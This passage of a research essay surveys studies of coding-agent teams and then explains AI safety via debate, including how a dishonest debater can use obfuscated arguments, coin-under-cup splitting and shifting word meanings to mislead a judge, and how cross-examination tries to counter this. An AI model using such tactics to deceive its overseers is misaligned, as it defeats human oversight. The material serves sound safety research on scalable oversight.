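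Chacón Sartori then gave the clashing halves to another agent to merge. With the full description, that agent reached 89 percent, as good as one agent writing alone. An automatically generated list of the clashes made no difference to an agent that lacked the description. That would make sense if the agent was struggling to work out which convention the class should follow, since a list of disagreements doesn't settle that. Because he told the agents to disagree, the experiment shows how a mismatch causes problems but not how often agents would produce one unprompted.

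*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used more natural conflicts. In each of its 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries, two agents had to add different features to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers confirmed that the features were compatible by writing solutions that contained all of them and passed every test. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, succeeded together on about 25 percent of the tasks. A single agent implementing both features succeeded about twice as often.

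The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same lines, but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. In 42 percent of the 50 failures the researchers read closely, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.

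On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Larger teams may also have had more features to get right, which would lower the rate even if the agents had no trouble coordinating.

Newer models have the same problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests. In some pairs, both requests needed changes to the same code, and those changes conflicted if simply combined, although a joint solution existed. In the others, the two pieces of new code had to share an interface. They could fail to match if, for instance, one agent wrote a function that returned a list while the other wrote code that needed a dictionary from it. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the final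 program met both requests.

| How the agents worked | Clashing requests | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents at once, with the best messaging system | 32 | 77 |
| Two agents at once, each shown both requests | 56 | 83 |

Most of the loss disappeared when the second agent could read what the first had done, and taking turns cost about the same as working in parallel. Unlike the relay players, these agents had no ten-minute limit. Taking turns also caused some trouble, because an agent that saw its predecessor's edits as a separate history was more likely to overwrite them.

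On the clashing requests, Mediratta and colleagues let each agent run the tests for its own half while it worked. The two halves worked together only 38 percent of the time, whereas a single agent with both sets of tests succeeded 98 percent of the time. In 58 percent of the failures of agents working at once on clashing requests, each half passed its own tests, so a supervisor who tested the halves separately would have approved both, but no way of combining them passed both sets of tests.

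These figures don't measure how often ordinary programming tasks interact, because the researchers kept only pairs of tasks that do. For clashing requests, they discarded any pair whose two correct solutions worked when simply merged.

### When larger teams succeed

How much a team of agents gains or loses over a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same total amount of computation for each. On financial analysis, the best kind of team raised the average score from 35 to 63 percent, because agents could research filings, news and other sources separately. On a planning game in which players craft objects step by step, the single agent scored 57 percent and the teams scored between 17 and 35 percent.

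Part of that fall came from unnecessary work, such as one agent in a team looking up a recipe that takes a single step to find while another checked an inventory everybody could already see. At fixing faults in existing software, teams did 2 to 15 percent worse than single agents in relative terms. But Kim and colleagues used only 20 of these tasks, too few to measure such a small difference well.

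Several large teams have since built substantial programs. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, mention a team of 16 Claude agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a working version of Linux. The team had an existing compiler, GCC, as a reference, so it could check the behaviour of the whole program as well as its parts.

ProgramBench is a collection of 200 tasks that pose a similar challenge. Agents receive a program that they can run but not read, and have to write their own version from scratch. Hidden tests then compare how the two programs behave. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave teams of different sizes six hours on the five hardest tasks. One agent passed 19 percent of the tests on average and 128 agents passed 29 percent. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 34 percent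 with one agent to 51 percent with 128 and 55 percent with 1,024.

The agents in these teams had no manager, but they kept their work compatible in several ways. Each announced what it was about to work on, published what it had learned, and merged its code into a shared version only after testing it. In one project, workers announced an interface first and then wrote separate commands to fit it. In another, several agents approved a contribution, then withdrew their approval after a different agent found a case in which it failed, until the author had fixed it. Zhan and colleagues varied only the number of agents, so their results don't show which of these practices mattered most. Larger teams also used far more computing power, so the gains are for a fixed amount of time, not a fixed amount of computing power.

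A shared copy of the code doesn't seem to be enough to coordinate agents. *AgentRoom* (2026) reports that agents working at the same time without coordination did worse than one agent. Agents given only a workspace that kept their files identical agreed on the text of the program but not on what it was supposed to do. A language model did most of the grading, so these results are less reliable than test scores.

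Another approach is to keep closely related code together. In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had a language model outline a project before any code was written, listing the functions in each file and which files use which others. Their system, Co-Coder, uses this outline to estimate how strongly the files depend on each other, and gives tightly connected files to the same agent. It handles files that nearly everything else depends on separately, and no agent starts a file until the files it needs are complete. On ten small projects, Co-Coder's code passed 68 percent of tests, compared with 57 percent when files were written one after another. Co-Coder also took a little over half the time and cost 28 percent less. On 18 larger projects the savings were greater, and the projects with the most dependencies between files gained the most.

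Co-Coder is the best evidence here for the designers' case, but it is also consistent with the claim that code is hard to split, since the system works by finding where not to split it. Somebody has to write the outline with the whole project in view, and the outline doesn't protect a dependency it leaves out, such as an unstated rule about the order of a list. Written structure seems to help in other settings too. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) gave agents one kind of aid at a time, such as function signatures, contracts for individual functions, or invariants for the whole program, and found that such aids raised pass rates on 20 ProgramBench tasks, even though the agents could already run the program they were copying.

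Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, asked which part of the work is worth dividing. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, teams led by one agent scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. A team did just as well at half the cost if the other agents only investigated the original program and made plans, while the leader wrote and checked all the code. Adding more agents to investigate kept improving the results up to at least 16 agents, but adding more to write code stopped helping after four, because the leader had more files to fit together. When the leader used a cheaper model to write the code, the team did worse than the leader would have done alone.

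Pieces of code have to fit each other, whereas facts about how a program behaves can accumulate, a bit like studies of a drug. On another set of tasks, where the agents were given a finished layout of files and functions to fill in, dividing up the writing worked best. Samway and colleagues had only 16 tasks of this kind, but the result is what we'd expect if the main difficulty is agreeing on how the pieces fit.

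A team of agents helps only a little on a typical project. Lyu and colleagues drew tasks at random and found that letting an agent delegate work to others raised its score by 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well.

Their results also show that separate tests can give a misleading picture of progress. In one set of tasks, where the hidden tests checked each module on its own, teams had passed 47 percent of them after five minutes and single agents 17 percent. On ProgramBench, where the tests run the complete program, neither had passed any by then. No test could pass until the file that joins the modules existed, and teams typically got to that file later than single agents did.

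In one long run, a team rebuilt an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The leader wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a different agent. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of those depended on the call stack, the interpreter's record of which functions are running. Two of the libraries needed access to this record, but no agent had provided it. No assignment covered that access, so a review of each agent's work against its own assignment could easily have missed the problem.

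Giving the whole program to one agent doesn't prevent every fault of this sort. Lyu and colleagues traced the cause of 49 cases in which a program lost abilities it previously had. In 30 of these, evenly divided between teams and single agents, an agent had edited code that every input passes through, and the new version rejected valid inputs meant for other features. In the teams' 15 cases, the agents nearly always tested their edit, but never with an input that it now rejected. For example, the leader of a team rebuilding a compiler added a check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, which occurs in every line that imports another file. The leader then ran 27 tests, but they all used one-line programs, so none could reveal the mistake.

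## What goes wrong for debate when claims are tightly coupled?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate about a large change to a program. The AI reviewer attacks one function, then one step in that function's trace, and finally the version of a library, which a person can look up. The judge needs to understand very little, but the reviewer has to know a great deal to pick the branch with the fault every time.

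Suppose the change contains 50 functions, the trace of each has 20 steps, and one of these 1,000 steps is wrong. A reviewer who knows that something is wrong, but not where, has to guess, and will pick the faulty step one time in 1,000. The other 999 times, the coder defends a correct step, the judge agrees, and the coder wins with a broken program. A judge who checks one step can draw a conclusion about all 1,000 only if the reviewer would have picked a faulty step whenever there was one.

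Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that the "magic" comes from using the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is. To bring this knowledge out, her team wrote a rule that a debater must give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. If there is a flaw and the debater knows where it is, it regains those points by winning, but if its opponent has made no mistake, it keeps losing points without finding anything.

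### A coupled fault that debate can handle

Tightly coupled claims are harmless if the opponent understands how they are coupled. Take the program from earlier in which *add* puts each new number at the end of a list and *find* works only on lists that are in order. Alice argues that a user can always find a number after adding it, and supports this with the claims that *add* puts the number in the list and that *find* gives the right answer for any ordered list. Both claims are true, so Bob would lose if he disputed either. But he can dispute whether they are enough by adding 4 to [2, 5, 9] and then searching for it, which a judge can follow in a minute.

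Debate rules need to let a debater dispute how claims fit together, as well as individual claims. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in their experiments sometimes made claims that were all correct but misleading together. An honest opponent who had to pick one claim to dispute could not answer this. The researchers therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything the debaters had said in it, so an honest debater could attack the combination of claims.

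This rule lets Bob object, but he still has to know what to say. If he knew that the program sometimes loses numbers but not when, he could not produce the example.

### Debates about physics

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first part of this work in *Writeup*. In the second half of 2019, people played the part of the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who knew less physics. The honest debater defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one, and the judge had to pick the right answer. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

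The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight in water.)

At first the debaters wrote freely in turns of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to collect judgements from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers worried that these workers were rushing, but debates still failed when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or steer the discussion away from a weak point.

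The team then divided debates into rounds. Each debater made two to four short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round covered only one disputed objection. Whoever won the last round won the debate. The researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, so that their rules would have to work even when the choice was bad. In later experiments they also screened the judges, who had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

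These changes, along with cross-examination to counter debaters who exploited ambiguous wording, dealt with several problems. But the team had no solution for arguments too big or confusing for either debater to understand.

Barnes ran into one while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting out of two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water must go equally far from both, since otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. For the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was mistaken, even though she knew everything the dishonest side knew.

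A judge might find the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing, but only by comparing two whole arguments about physics, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Barnes and colleagues expected such comparisons to work less well in subjects that judges don't understand.

Geoffrey Irving, who hired Barnes at OpenAI, recalled on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that her team kept finding and fixing flaws in the rules until it got stuck on this one. He said there was still no good solution.

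### One false step that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests can prove that a number is not prime without finding anything that divides it. For example, if an odd number n is prime, dividing 2<sup>n−1</sup> by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation does not involve 7 or 13, whose product is 91.

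Suppose neither debater can find the two primes whose product is RSA-2048, and Alice claims that the number is itself prime. She supports this by claiming that no prime below some number X divides it, and that none between X and the number itself does either. She chooses X so that both claims seem equally likely. Bob runs a test like the one above and learns that at least one claim is false, but not which. Whichever he disputes, Alice splits that range in two, and he has to guess again. If Bob could always identify a false half, he could follow the false claims down to one of the primes in about a thousand rounds, so choosing reliably is as hard as factoring the number, which he can't do.

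Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work on a judge. Alice can say that the proof behind Bob's test also contains a mistake she can't locate. But Bob can reply that this proof is much easier to check than RSA-2048 is to factor. Somebody would probably have found any mistake in the proof, whereas nobody should expect Bob to find the primes. The trick becomes more dangerous when the judge can't tell which of two searches is harder.

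*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. He chooses two primes and gives their product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know that no factor lies in a range where Bob has put one, he can prove it wrong. This relies on multiplication being easy and factoring being hard. For some other problems, including one built from a cryptographic hash function, it is too hard to make a suitable example with a known answer. The copy could also say that it doesn't know. Bob would then have to convince the judge that his problem was no harder than the original, and the researchers did not know how to make that comparison precise.

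### Coins under cups

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false statement. Say Alice wants to defend the statement F, that 9 is prime. She tosses a coin under a cup, where nobody can see it. Let A be the statement that this coin shows heads. Alice makes two claims:

1. A.
2. If A, then F.

If both claims were true, F would follow. But in formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one claim is false, claim 2 if the coin shows heads and claim 1 if it shows tails, and Bob has an even chance of picking it.

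If Bob disputes claim 1, Alice covers another coin. Let B be the statement that it shows heads. She now defends A with two smaller claims:

- 1.1. If B, then A.
- 1.2. If claim 1.1 is true, then A.

If he disputes claim 2 instead, she uses a coin whose heads we call C:

- 2.1. If C, then claim 2.
- 2.2. If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2.

Each pair again implies the claim above it. If that claim is true, both members of the pair are true, but if it is false, one member is false and the new coin determines which.

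| Coin A | Next coin | The only false claim of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | B is heads | 1.1 |
| Tails | B is tails | 1.2 |
| Heads | C is heads | 2.1 |
| Heads | C is tails | 2.2 |

The four rows are equally likely, so each of the four claims has a 75 percent chance of being true. Alice can keep splitting claims this way. After ten rounds, the full argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and exactly one of them is false. Checking one at random has a 1-in-1,024 chance of finding it. Alice doesn't have to write out all 1,024, because she splits only the claim that Bob disputes, and ten coins are enough for the whole debate. At the end, Bob can honestly say only that the last claim has a 1-in-1,024 chance of being false, and the judge will almost certainly find it true.

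Now suppose Bob can look under the cups. Coin A shows him which half of the argument contains the false claim, the next coin shows which quarter, and after ten looks he finds it. The claims still depend on each other as before, so the coupling alone did not make the argument impossible to refute.

The same is true of code. If a program with 20 functions freezes once a month, both debaters know there is a fault. Suppose the cause is the one described earlier, in which three functions lock files and wait for each other. A reviewer who picks three functions at random has a 1-in-1,140 chance of finding the right ones. A reviewer who suspects the locks can list which file each function holds and which it needs, and then see the loop.

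Arguments can also be obfuscated when their claims place no restrictions on each other, as with the thousand bottles. If a chemist mixes a drop from each and finds poison, both debaters know that at least one bottle is poisoned. Alice can still defend the claim that every bottle is clean, because whichever one Bob opens will probably be clean.

### Why honest arguments look the same

A physics debater can't use covered coins, but Barnes and Christiano describe a similar strategy. The dishonest debater looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After doing this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions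 to support nearly anything.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. They drew three of the arguments as trees, for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each tree has the main question at the top and subquestions below it, with an honest and a dishonest answer to each. A tree has a flaw if a dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one, or if the answers to some subquestions don't support the answer above them. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by checking every entry. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of a tree contained the mistake.

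Judges could reject all such arguments if honest ones looked different, but honest arguments also became long and fragile. One honest argument tree had around 30 entries with less than half of it written out. At the ends of its branches, the largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities was 100 percent against 96 percent. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

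The two kinds of debate therefore look nearly identical to the judge. In both, one debater says a long argument is very unlikely to contain a flaw, and the other says it probably contains one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one.

It would help if judges could spot arguments that differ from how the debater reached the answer, but honest experts make such arguments too when they recognize an answer from experience and have to invent a step-by-step argument for someone without that experience. The opponent could also start a debate about whether the argument is deliberately obscure. Barnes told AXRP that in mechanics she might be suspicious of a complicated argument about forces, because arguments about energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument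 looks like. Most judges would be in that position, and experts would find it hard to justify to them a feeling that an approach will get messy.

The evidence for this is rather thin. Barnes said in the same interview that her team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can generally write arguments whose flaws are hard to find. The researchers had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that people could get good at it with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. So the experiments show that honest debaters sometimes get stuck, but not how often an expert with more time would.

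### Four claims at 75 percent

If Bob can't find the false claim, he could at least state how likely each claim is, but this requires a different way of scoring debates. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and Bob says 98 percent while Alice says 99.99 percent. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98 times in 100, and training will teach debaters to exaggerate.

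Barnes and Christiano scored debaters by how much the outcome favoured one debater's probabilities over the other's. With natural logarithms, Alice gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, she loses nearly 0.09 points per claim, so debaters who care about their expected score do best by being honest.

However, accurate probabilities for individual claims can still be badly misleading about the whole argument. In the coin example with four claims, Bob should give each claim a 75 percent chance of being true. Anyone who treats the claims as independent will multiply these figures and conclude that all four are true with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. The correct probability is zero, because one of the claims is always false. With 1,024 claims, the same mistake gives 37 percent.

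The 75 percent figures are marginal probabilities, which describe each claim taken alone. The joint probability, that all four claims are true, could be anywhere from 0 to 75 percent depending on how the errors coincide, so Bob can't express what he knows by rating the claims separately.

The researchers' solution was conditioning, which means that a debater answering a question assumes the opponent's answers to the opponent's own earlier questions are correct. Bob gives the first claim a 75 percent chance of being true. If it is true, the false one is among the other three, so he gives the second claim 67 percent. If the first two are true, he gives the third 50 percent, and if the first three are true, he gives the fourth zero. Multiplying 3/4 by 2/3 by 1/2 by 0 gives zero, which is correct because the four claims can't all be true.

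Conditioning fixes the arithmetic but doesn't identify the false claim. It can also make a correct forecast look wrong. Bob gives the fourth claim no chance of being true, yet a judge who checks that claim alone will find it true three times out of four. Bob's zero applies only if the first three claims are true, which happens one time in four, and in that case the fourth is false. To test his forecast, the judge has to check the other three claims as well. With 1,024 claims, the condition for the last forecast holds only one time in 1,024. A later design, prover-estimator debate, makes more use of this kind of uncertainty.

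### What limited debaters can verify

Theorists describe the power of debate with complexity classes, which group questions by the resources needed to answer them. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long it took. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A computer can try every line of play in turn and reuse the same memory, but it may need longer than the age of the universe.

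Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, even though the judge has only polynomial time. According to Barnes and colleagues, adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be exponentially long. Making such a question slightly longer can double the length of its proof.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater in the original framework had to be able to simulate an exponential number of steps. If every claim in an argument splits in two at each of a hundred levels, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> claims at the bottom. The debate takes only a hundred rounds, but an opponent who had to search all those claims for a flaw, at a billion per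 second, would need about 40 trillion years.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have only a reasonable amount of time, we can essentially trust only conclusions in the much smaller class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. In this class, Merlin gives Arthur a proof short enough to read, and Arthur checks it in a reasonable time, using random choices and accepting a small chance of error. Arguments that debaters can search in full are also short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano said that for these arguments, both debaters could write down their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for mistakes, without any complicated debate.

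Nobody had expected AI systems to have unlimited computing power. The researchers had hoped that a clever system could use its concepts to find the flaw without a search. In the debate about counting primes, the location of the false total leads the opponent to the flaw in this way, but even that debate depends on what the opponent can count.

Suppose both debaters know the total for a large range and can count exactly in small intervals, but can only estimate the counts for ranges in between. Alice overstates the total by 4. Each time she splits a range, she adjusts her estimates to add up to the count she claimed for it, which spreads the excess over both halves. Bob knows the total is wrong but can't tell which half is worse, so he guesses. If there are 1,024 small intervals and only four end up with a false count, he has a 1-in-256 chance of reaching one of them. If he could count the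 larger ranges exactly, he would find an error in ten rounds.

An opponent can still check a long argument by guessing where the errors are if it would take many errors to make the conclusion false, as with the drug studies earlier. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one error is enough. If Alice says that a majority of 99 papers support a claim, and she counts only 50 that do, a single bad paper among them makes her wrong, so Bob may have to check all 50.

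Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either small enough or robust enough to check like this. They were also concerned about knowledge a model has picked up from patterns in its training data. On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In a debate, the model would have to claim how well the rule worked on each half of the data, then split each half and do the same again. Neither debater remembers the data in enough detail to say where such a claim goes wrong. She concluded that debate was significantly less powerful than her team had hoped. Buhl and colleagues say their safety case for debate still needs, among other things, a solution to obfuscated arguments.

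### The same trouble without an opponent

Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question among copies of an AI assistant, can go wrong in the same way even though it has no dishonest debater. Suppose the person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. They will get the right answer if they ask one copy to run a primality test and others to check the proof behind it. But if they split the possible factors into a thousand ranges and give one to each copy, every copy may search its range without finding a factor and report that there is none. At least 998 of these reports will be correct, since only two primes divide the number, but together they imply that RSA-2048 is prime. The developers then train the next assistant to give this wrong answer directly.

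Assistants could prevent this by admitting when they didn't know, but the person would then have no answer until they thought of a better way to split the question. In a reply to a reader of *Debate update*, the researchers explained that in amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. People can't always tell such a split from a good one without examining the whole tree of questions.

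Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that every method of scalable oversight could run into this problem once AI systems do work that people can't reliably check. He included constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles. He thought this was fairly likely but not certain.

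## Can cross-examination hold a debater to one story?

Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She supports this by claiming that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first subclaim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list looks fine on its own, but she has counted 5 twice, because she takes "between" to include 5 in whichever range Bob disputes.

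Bob can win this debate by pointing out that the two ranges overlap. Winning is harder when the judge has only just met the ambiguous term. In one of Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble inside an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg's displacement" can mean the volume below the waterline of either the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more once the air has gone, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. An increase in the volume displaced by the ice and air together would, but that volume doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

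Judges can't simply penalize ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. Each argument could be at most 250 characters, which left little room for definitions. Bob could ask Alice what she means before he chooses a branch, but a large argument contains more ambiguous terms than a short debate can settle. He could also wait until she has defended one branch and then explain that her meaning makes the other fail, but the researchers found that judges did not reliably follow this explanation.

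### Questioning a copy that can't see the debate

Cross-examination is meant to counter this trick. Each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The debate then moves on to one branch of the argument. The opponent can later return to any earlier statement and ask the copy saved there a question of up to 200 characters. That copy has access to the debate up to its own statement, but not to the choice of branch that followed. The opponent can then quote the question and answer to the judge instead of making an argument. The judge doesn't see the rest of the questioning, so the unquoted questions take up none of the judge's time.

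Suppose Bob asks a saved copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, he disputes her claim that there are two primes in that range, since only 7 is left. If it says yes, he disputes whether her subclaims add up to the total. Because Bob can quote the copy's answer, Alice can no longer choose a meaning after seeing where he attacks. She could refuse to answer clearly, but Bob can quote that too, which should make it hard for her to rely on the claim later. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

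The copying is easy with a language model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their work on doubly-efficient debate that developers don't need to run several copies, because they can remove the earlier messages from the model's input and query the same model again.

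Human debaters can't erase their memories, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes. One is backtracking. If Alice answers a question in a way that Bob didn't expect, the debate returns to the round he asked about, Alice confirms her answer, and Bob can make different choices from there. Once a debate finishes without backtracking, each side has predicted all the answers it needed, which has the same effect as holding the other side to them. But a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back, so the method depends on debaters acting in good faith.

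The other substitute uses teams of two. Each debater's teammate leaves the room while Alice and Bob debate. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her teammate reads the debate only up to the original statement, along with any notes Alice made about what she meant, and answers the same question Alice answered. Bob's teammate then sees the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Alice's teammate. If the guess is correct, Bob wins the debate.

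The researchers had not tested this, and readers soon found a problem. If Alice has been honest, the two answers may look alike, but Bob's teammate will still guess correctly half the time. A team that expects to lose should therefore always issue a challenge. One suggestion was to ask a yes-or-no question and let Bob win if Alice and her teammate answer differently. But Bob could then ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree.

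### Two suspects in separate rooms

Police use the same idea when they question two suspects separately. The suspects can agree on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the police have asked the other. In the 1980s, theorists developed this into the multi-prover interactive proof, in which a checker with limited time questions two or more very powerful provers who cannot communicate. One prover can convince such a checker of the answers to questions in PSPACE, and two separated provers can do the same for NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are far too long for anybody to read.

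Suppose a proof is a table with 2<sup>100</sup> entries. If the checker questions only Carol, she can invent each entry to fit the ones she has already given. A second prover, Dan, makes this risky. The checker asks Carol for three entries and Dan for one of those three, and their answers must match, though neither knows what the other has been asked. If they invent entries to suit each question, their answers will eventually differ, so their safest plan is to answer as if both were reading from the same complete table, even though nobody has written it. Separate questioning can therefore supply the commitment that the PCP theorem requires, and the theorem's encoding then makes a single error visible almost everywhere in the table.

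Barnes and colleagues used a similar idea to extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose a computation takes 2<sup>100</sup> steps, and Alice gives the wrong result. Bob can ask for the state of the computer's memory halfway through, dispute one of the halves, and repeat this until only one step remains, which takes about a hundred rounds. This works without cross-examination if the judge can read a complete description of the memory. If the memory is too large for that, Alice has to describe it loosely, and she can change what she meant in each round.

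Cross-examination lets Bob ask copies of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, about any bit of the memory at any moment. If the copies usually give the same answer, Alice is effectively committed to every state of the memory, and Bob can trace the error to one step. That step involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it. If Alice changes one of those bits to make the step look correct, Bob can ask the early copies about it and quote their answer.

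This argument assumes unlimited computing power. It also assumes that Bob knows how copies of Alice would answer, because both debaters are copies of one model and so each knows everything the other does. In practice, a debater that spends its effort on its own case could easily fail to predict its opponent's answers. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* lists debate with cross-examination separately from ordinary debate, but notes that debate can solve fewer problems if the players don't play optimally. Cross-examination also doesn't lift the limit that Barnes and Christiano later described for realistic debaters, which is the much smaller complexity class MA.

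### A second meaning of cross-examination

Theorists also use "cross-examination" for a simpler procedure, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single mistake. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge then has to read. Suppose a circuit has about a million simple logic operations, and Alice writes down the result of each one. Bob needs 20 bits to say where a mistake is. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's claimed result for that operation, and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit.

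Writing everything down commits Alice to one story without the need for copies, but it only works for computations she can write out in full. Earlier work on doubly-efficient debate shows that the honest debater's effort then grows only slightly faster than the length of the computation. In both procedures, Bob still has to know which part of Alice's argument to challenge.

### 464 rounds or one

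The game with the ring of 101 people illustrates how much that knowledge matters. Cleve and colleagues show that two players must fail on at least one of the 202 possible pairs of questions if the referee questions them separately.

A careful pair of players will fail on exactly one question. If the referee picks questions at random, the players survive one round with probability 201/202 and n independent rounds with probability (201/202)<sup>n</sup>. The referee needs 140 rounds for an even chance of catching them and 464 for a 90 percent chance. A referee who knows the players' plan can catch them in a single round. For example, if the plan alternates the colours all the way round, persons 101 and 1 both wear red, so the referee asks one player about person 101 and the other about person 1.

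The referee has to run the 464 rounds separately, because players who receive a batch of questions at once can coordinate their mistakes across the batch. Ran Raz proved that for this game, the chance of surviving a batch falls much more slowly than the product of the separate chances. *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (2009) extends this kind of result to players who share entangled particles.

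The ring is a hard case for random questions because a false story about it can be almost entirely right. In the random parity systems described earlier, by contrast, every assignment almost certainly breaks at least 40 percent of the constraints. The referee can ask one player for the three values in a random constraint and ask the other for one of those values. The second player's answers form a fixed assignment, so they break the chosen constraint at least 40 percent of the time. When they do, the first player's answers must either break it too or differ from the second player's on at least one of the three values. The referee therefore catches the players at least 13 percent of the time in each round, and 17 rounds are enough for a 90 percent chance of catching them.

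Cross-examination can also hold a programmer to one story. In the earlier example, *add* and *find* were inconsistent about the order of a list, and it was unclear which function was wrong. Bob can ask one copy of the programmer whether the program keeps the list in order. If it says yes, *add* is wrong, and if it says no, *find* is wrong. A programmer who blames whichever function Bob isn't questioning will contradict a copy. But Bob has to think to ask about the order.

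Cross-examination may not help Bob if he has no particular suspicion. If every copy of the programmer describes every step of a faulty program in the same way, Bob has no contradiction to quote and still has to guess which step is wrong. Cross-examination holds a debater to one story but doesn't find the flaw, so it doesn't prevent obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the mistake. Repeated halving would find the clash on the ring, but few programs divide so neatly.

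### When honest debaters slip

Honest debaters may contradict themselves too. The rules that Barnes and colleagues describe allow about ten attempts at a question, and the questioner chooses which answer to show the judge. If an honest model gives an odd answer 5 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. A judge who sees only the odd answer may conclude that the model is lying, while a liar who has settled on one false story looks reliable.

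The argument about the long computation relies only on the copies' most common answer, so a judge could ask to see all ten answers. One odd answer out of ten is weak evidence of dishonesty, but an even split suggests that the debater has no settled meaning. This would make the method fairer to honest debaters, but it would also let dishonest ones get away with an occasional slip.

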